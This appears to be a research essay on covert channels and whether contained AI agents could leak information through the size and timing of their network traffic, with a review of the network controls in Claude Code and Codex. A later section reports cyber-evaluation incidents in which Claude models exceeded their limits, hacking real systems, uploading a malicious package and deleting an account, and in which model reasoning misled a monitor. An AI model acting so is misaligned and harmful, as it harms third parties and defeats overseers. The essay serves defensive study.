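Take a telegraph line that carries one symbol per second, either 0 or 1, and flips each symbol with probability p. Its capacity in bits per second is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the line flips one symbol in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits per second. If it flips 45 in 100, the capacity falls to about 0.007, so each reliable bit takes more than two minutes. The capacity reaches zero only at 50 in 100, when the output is unrelated to the input. Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message, which lets a sender trade speed for reliability. Lampson relied on this result when he wrote that any nonzero effect a program had on the system, however small, could carry information reliably.

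Researchers have calculated the exact capacity of a covert channel for very simple systems. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (2014) cites a proof that when two programs take turns on a shared processor with jobs of equal size, one can pass the other about 0.69 bits per time slot.

### The Orange Book thresholds

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned the idea of limiting the rate into guidance in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The guidance was for computers that held information at several levels of secrecy. It accepted that some slow channels were too deeply built into a system's design to remove at a reasonable cost, and gave three figures:

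- A rate above 100 bits per second was "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed.
- A rate below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most applications.
- Wherever possible, a system should be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

The 1993 guide interpreted this more strictly. It recommended eliminating channels above 0.1 bits per second where possible and reducing the others to 1 bit per second or less. Developers who wanted one of the higher security ratings had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate their rates, but the limits were only guidelines. The guide states that the values of 0.1 and 1 "are not justified based on any specific policy".

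According to the guide, audit records generally cannot show what information leaked, because the sender could have encrypted it first. They may also fail to distinguish covert from innocent use of the same operation.

Two examples in the guide show why no single threshold suits every system. In one, a computer holds up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2.1 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" rate, would leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide calls that threat negligible. In the other, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

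| Secret | Size in bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no fact | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Key from the guide's example | 64 | 0.6 seconds | 1 minute 4 seconds | 10 minutes 40 seconds |
| Modern encryption key | 256 | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 42 minutes 40 seconds |
| One satellite image | 2,097,152 | 5.8 hours | 24 days | 243 days |

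A channel that would take most of a month to leak one picture can leak a modern key in a little over four minutes, and that key may decrypt all the pictures. Moskowitz and Kang therefore argued in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge the danger, and proposed an additional measure for short messages. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes and systems that fail only if information escapes continuously at a high enough rate.

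*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) extends the argument to programs that can reason. A conventional program has no particular reason to leak the most damaging part of a customer's record, but a reasoning agent could use a very small channel capacity to leak the one fact that would do the most harm, such as whether the customer has a certain diagnosis. Limiting the number of leaked bits therefore does not necessarily limit the harm. The note is theoretical and reports no experiment. It accepts that rate limits still work where the harm depends on leaking many bits, as with the satellite images.

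Current US guidance no longer sets a universal maximum rate for covert channels. The federal control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, leaves that limit to each organisation. The accompanying guidance in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth* states that covert channels usually cannot be eliminated completely without significantly affecting performance.

### Four premises about a contained agent

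Applied to an agent, the theory gives an argument with four premises:

1. The agent influences some feature of its traffic that is visible from outside.
2. Someone outside observes that feature.
3. The agent and the observer share a convention about what it means.
4. The containment leaves the feature free to vary.

If all four hold, the agent can signal outward in principle. The argument does not show that any agent would try, and it matters only where easier routes are blocked. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* similarly notes that a malicious user who is cleared to read secret data doesn't need a covert channel to leak it. There is little public evidence that anyone used covert channels in the 20th century. Millen recalls a workshop where Bob Morris, a US government computer security scientist, answered only "Yes" when asked whether they had really been used.

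Software libraries, queues and other traffic add noise between an agent's decisions and the network, which could obscure any pattern. As with the telegraph line, this noise lowers the channel's capacity but doesn't bring it to zero unless the observations become entirely independent of the agent's choices. The same is true of noise added deliberately. According to the 1993 guide, adding programs that disturb a channel at random could cut the rate of typical channels by up to about 75%. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes to send, and after a 75% cut it would take about 17 minutes.

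Noise still matters when time is short, because the total leak is at most the channel's capacity multiplied by the time available. Noise might protect a long document during a ten-minute task, but it would not protect a short fact, or a key that the agent handles every day for months. Noise also makes a channel less attractive to attackers. According to the guide, they were much less likely to use shared-processor channels than noiseless ones, partly because background programs disturbed the shared-processor channels.

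A signal can do harm only if someone receives it. Many contained agents send their traffic over a company's own network to a provider the company trusts, but beyond that network the traffic usually crosses equipment that other organisations run. *Networks Without User Observability* (Pfitzmann and Waidner, 1986) warned that network operators could easily see when, how much and with whom people communicated, even with end-to-end encryption. The approved services also see the requests arrive.

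Millen points out that the classic attack needed a cooperating receiver program running at the same time as the sender. Network traffic relaxes the timing requirement, since an observer can record it and interpret it later, but someone who can see the traffic may not be cooperating with the sender. An attacker who has tampered with the agent and can also watch the network can easily act as the receiver. If nobody has tampered with the agent, it is much more doubtful that anyone outside would be looking for a signal.

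An observer can't learn anything from a pattern without knowing what it stands for. In the 1993 guide's examples, the sender and receiver agree on this beforehand. That is easy when the sender is a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function, because whoever writes it can build the convention into it. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) design an operating system for agents with comparable attackers in mind. These attackers might plant malicious code in an agent's components or malicious instructions in the material it reads. The design also treats covert channels as a threat.

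It is harder to explain how an agent that nobody has tampered with could come to share a convention. Schroeder de Witt suggests that agents with similar knowledge may converge on the same choice without communicating, because it stands out to all of them. The note cites experiments in which language models did this in coordination games. These experiments support only part of the premise, because two agents could agree on which fact is most important without agreeing on which traffic pattern represents it. Schroeder de Witt also cites preliminary work suggesting that reliable coordination on a scheme depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. The lack of a convention is therefore a good reason to doubt that an agent could signal spontaneously to a stranger. It offers little protection against an attacker who supplies the convention, and possibly not much more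 against signalling between copies of the same model.

The only objection that defeats this argument outright is that traffic can be fixed. If the traffic looks the same whatever the agent does, the agent cannot signal through it. This is Lampson's masking applied to a network. Ordinary containment does not go this far. A list of approved addresses restricts where requests can go, and a content filter restricts what they contain, but neither fixes when the agent sends them. Fixing one feature of the traffic can also leave another free to vary, and Lampson's doubt that every channel can be found applies here too.

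### Why classifier scores do not measure capacity

The experiments on chatbots and agents measured unintended leakage. A covert channel's capacity depends on the best inputs a deliberate sender can choose. Such a sender may transmit information successfully even where a classifier fails on ordinary traffic.

A high classifier score also does not necessarily mean that an agent can use the channel to send signals, because the agent may have no control over the topic or task that the classifier recognises. The scores describe whole conversations or tasks, whereas capacity is a rate, so even a perfect score would not show how many bits could pass in an hour.

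Base rates matter less for a deliberate signal as well, because an accomplice may already know which agent to watch and when.

Large fixed-size packets all but defeated Wei and colleagues' classifier, but nobody in that test was trying to get a message through, so the result doesn't show that the defence would stop a deliberate channel. To rule one out, a defender needs an argument that covers everything the sender could do.

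### Remedies and their costs

Disconnecting an agent from the network removes its traffic and any signal in it. The agent can't search the web or use a model on a provider's servers, so its operator has to run a model locally and supply copies of whatever data it needs. The results still have to leave the system. Like the bill in Lampson's example, they are a legitimate channel that could carry a hidden message, and checking them takes time.

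Fixing the size and timing of packets removes their variation while keeping the connection. *RFC 9347*, by Hopps, specifies a tunnel between two network points that sends packets of one size at a constant rate. The IETF, which develops internet standards, notes that the older method of padding each packet separately can leave much of the available bandwidth unused. The newer tunnel wastes less by packing several small packets, or parts of large ones, into each fixed-size packet.

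A constant rate still wastes bandwidth or adds delay when traffic comes in bursts. If an agent needs a million bits per second at its busiest but averages only ten thousand, a tunnel fast enough for the peak would carry 99% filler, while a slower one would make the agent wait. The tunnel also hides the traffic pattern only between its two ends. If the accomplice could be at one of the approved services, traffic leaving the far end has to follow the fixed schedule too. In the AgenticOS design, a gateway pads and paces everything an agent sends to the outside world, which aims to reduce the capacity of covert channels rather than remove them.

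Relays that store requests and release them later weaken the link between when the agent acts and when an observer sees the result. The "network pump" that Ira Moskowitz proposed holds each packet for a random time. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory (2011)* notes that this reduces a timing channel's capacity but does not close it, and that it also slows down honest users. If an agent needs each answer before it can make its next request, holding 40 requests for an average of 30 seconds each would add 20 minutes to its task.

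A relay also cannot hold packets indefinitely. *Covert Bits Through Queues (2016)* cites research that treats the problem as a game pitting a covert sender and receiver against a jammer, with limits on how much the jammer can store or how long it can delay packets. To remove timing information completely, a relay would have to release packets on a schedule that does not depend on when they arrived. It would have to send filler whenever no packets were waiting, so it would have the same overhead as a constant-rate tunnel.

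Measures from the older literature that slow a system down less do not transfer well to this problem. The 1993 guide describes "fuzzy time", which makes a computer's clock slightly unreliable so that programs on it cannot time each other precisely. This reduced performance by only 5 to 6% on one type of computer. But an observer on the outside network has a separate clock, which the operator of the contained system cannot make unreliable.

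## Documents and incident reports on contained agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that read and edit files and run commands, either on the user's computer or in the cloud. Both companies document how to limit the agent's network access. These limits mostly restrict where requests may go and, to a lesser extent, what they may contain. Neither company describes fixing the size or timing of the agent's traffic, which would be necessary to close a metadata channel.

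### Claude Code

Claude Code has a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination's name against a list of permitted names.

The list of allowed destinations starts empty. When a command needs a new destination, Claude Code normally asks the user, whose approval lasts for the session or longer. In the agent's automatic mode, a classifier reviews the destinations a command needs, and its approval lasts only while that command runs. An administrator can lock the list so that users cannot add to it.

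By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it controls where an encrypted request goes but does not inspect its content. An organisation that wants to inspect content can use its own proxy instead. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, while Claude's built-in web tools follow separate permission rules. Anthropic warns that the sandbox alone "is not a complete isolation boundary" and suggests running the whole program in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

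In Anthropic's default cloud environment, sessions can use their network to reach only the domains on a preset list, including package registries, which distribute software components.

### Codex

Codex blocks network access for commands by default, according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A user who enables access can also turn on a proxy that permits only listed destinations. Without the proxy, enabled access is unrestricted.

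Codex has a separate setting for web search, which by default uses a stored index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce exposure to malicious instructions on web pages. It should also prevent websites from receiving a request each time the agent looks something up.

In the cloud version, setup scripts can use the internet to install software, but the agent then works offline unless the user enables access. Any passwords or keys configured for the environment are available only during setup. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users who enable access can choose an empty list to fill in, a preset list of common software sources, or the whole internet. They can also restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally retrieve information from a server rather than submit it. The Chinese edition, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*,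 still described the same limits in September 2026.

In May, OpenAI (2026) also described how it runs Codex internally. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When a security alert concerns Codex, an AI system examines the user's original request, the agent's actions and any relevant network decision, then passes its analysis to the security team.

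### Destination, content and metadata

The table shows which property of the traffic each measure governs.

| Measure | Claude Code sandbox | Codex | Property governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | commands can reach nothing until someone approves a destination | default for commands and for the agent in the cloud | whether commands produce outside traffic at all |
| List of destinations | yes | yes, through the proxy or cloud settings | destination |
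| Limit on request types | not mentioned | optional | part of the content |
| Inspection of encrypted content | only with the organisation's own proxy | optional decryption to check request types | content |
| Limit on size, timing or number of requests | not mentioned | not mentioned | none |

Such limits may exist even though the documentation does not mention them. These documents mainly cover settings that users and administrators can change, and a server may limit the rate of requests for other reasons, such as preventing overload. But operators cannot conclude from these documents that the timing or size of an agent's requests is controlled.

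The omission fits the risks the companies set out to address. OpenAI lists malicious instructions in web pages, theft of code or secrets, harmful software and licensing problems. Restricting which destinations an agent can reach helps with all of these, but it helps less with leaks through metadata, because traffic to a permitted destination can still vary.

Blocking network access for commands is the strongest measure in the table, but the agent still connects to its model. When Codex runs on a laptop, the user's internet provider can see the size and timing of that traffic.

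*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) showed that permitted requests can carry information out of agent systems. The information was in the content of the requests, so someone who could decrypt and read them might have found it. If an agent signalled through metadata instead, the text of every request could be innocent. Leaks through content therefore show that a permitted connection can be misused, but not that an agent has used metadata.

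### Claude models on the open internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The same outside partner built all four exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

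| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | broke into unrelated companies' systems after its own target shut down |
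| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into an outside system after it had made its target unreachable and failed to abort the task |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, so the four incidents consist of seven runs. Each involved one copy of a model and 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. The company at first regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real after only about 1 in 100 of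 its actions. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Anthropic's own assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence, evade oversight, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the assigned exercise. One of its results is a reason for some caution about what the models said. When asked whether its actions might cause real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic describes the effect as not large, and it concerns answers to later questions, not an attempt to hide actions during the incident. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation.

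### Why the incidents are not evidence of signalling

In these incidents, the models were told they were offline, but nothing enforced this, and they used the connection when they found it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents also show that some models will keep working on a task outside its intended limits, which makes correct configuration more important.

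They are not evidence of metadata signalling, because the models had an open internet connection and did not need a covert channel. The models were also trying to obtain secret information for their exercise, not to pass any to someone outside. Nothing in the assessment suggests that anyone was watching for a pattern in their traffic or had agreed on what it would mean.

Opus 4.7 found accounts in the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI systems had left there. This is somewhat closer to communication between agents, but even if Anthropic is right, the accounts were readable traces of earlier break-ins, and the assessment doesn't treat them as messages or coordination.

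Two other cases from the same summer involved different failures. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also notes OpenAI's 21 July disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence that an agent may defeat containment, because the environment was supposed to be closed, but breaking out of an environment is different from signalling through the traffic it permits.

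### No known case of spontaneous signalling

None of the companies' documents, Anthropic's incident reports, or the studies of agent traffic describe an agent that signalled through metadata on its own initiative. Such a channel is possible in principle wherever an agent can vary traffic that an outsider sees and understands, but there is no public evidence that any agent has used one.

This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because these works had other aims. The traffic studies measured unintentional leaks. The largest search, Anthropic's, covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, for Claude to review. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. This kind of search can find an agent that reached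 a system it should not have, but it is much less likely to detect unusual timing in requests to a permitted system.

### What existing logs could reveal

OpenAI's logs contain some of the necessary information, although users have to turn on log export. The April 2026 notes in OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* list what the proxy records each time it allows or denies a connection:

- the time, to the millisecond
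- the destination and port
- the type of request, where known
- the decision and the reason for it

The proxy deliberately leaves out full web addresses, and the list includes no field for the size of a request. An investigator could reconstruct when an agent contacted each destination and roughly how often, but not how much it sent. The count would be approximate because the log records decisions, and a single connection can carry several requests. According to OpenAI, Codex's other logs record the length of the user's prompt, the number of tokens in each model response and how long each operation took. These would help an investigator reconstruct the agent's exchanges with its model.

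Anthropic mentions no built-in record of permitted connections in its description of the Claude Code sandbox, but says organisations can log traffic through their own proxy. A packet capture would give the most complete record of sizes and times, but neither company describes one as part of its product.

Even a complete record would show only a pattern, not its purpose. The 1993 US guide to covert channels had already noted this limit of audit records. Agents can pause because a server is slow, a calculation takes longer than usual or a person has to approve something. If real signals are rare, most of a detector's alarms could be false even if its false-alarm rate is low.

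A transcript could help explain a suspicious pattern, for example by showing whether the agent had a reason for a pause or a repeated request. But Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything that influences them, and that what they write can mislead a monitor. In the PyPI incident, one of its monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when the reasoning was included, because it persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

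A controlled experiment would be more informative than a search through old logs. When Anthropic studied the incidents, it replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence to see whether the model's actions changed. Researchers could similarly give an agent the same task many times, change only a secret that the task does not require, and test whether the size, timing or number of its requests changed. A consistent difference would show that the traffic reveals something about the secret. It would not prove that the agent meant to signal, because processing a different secret can change how long the agent takes.
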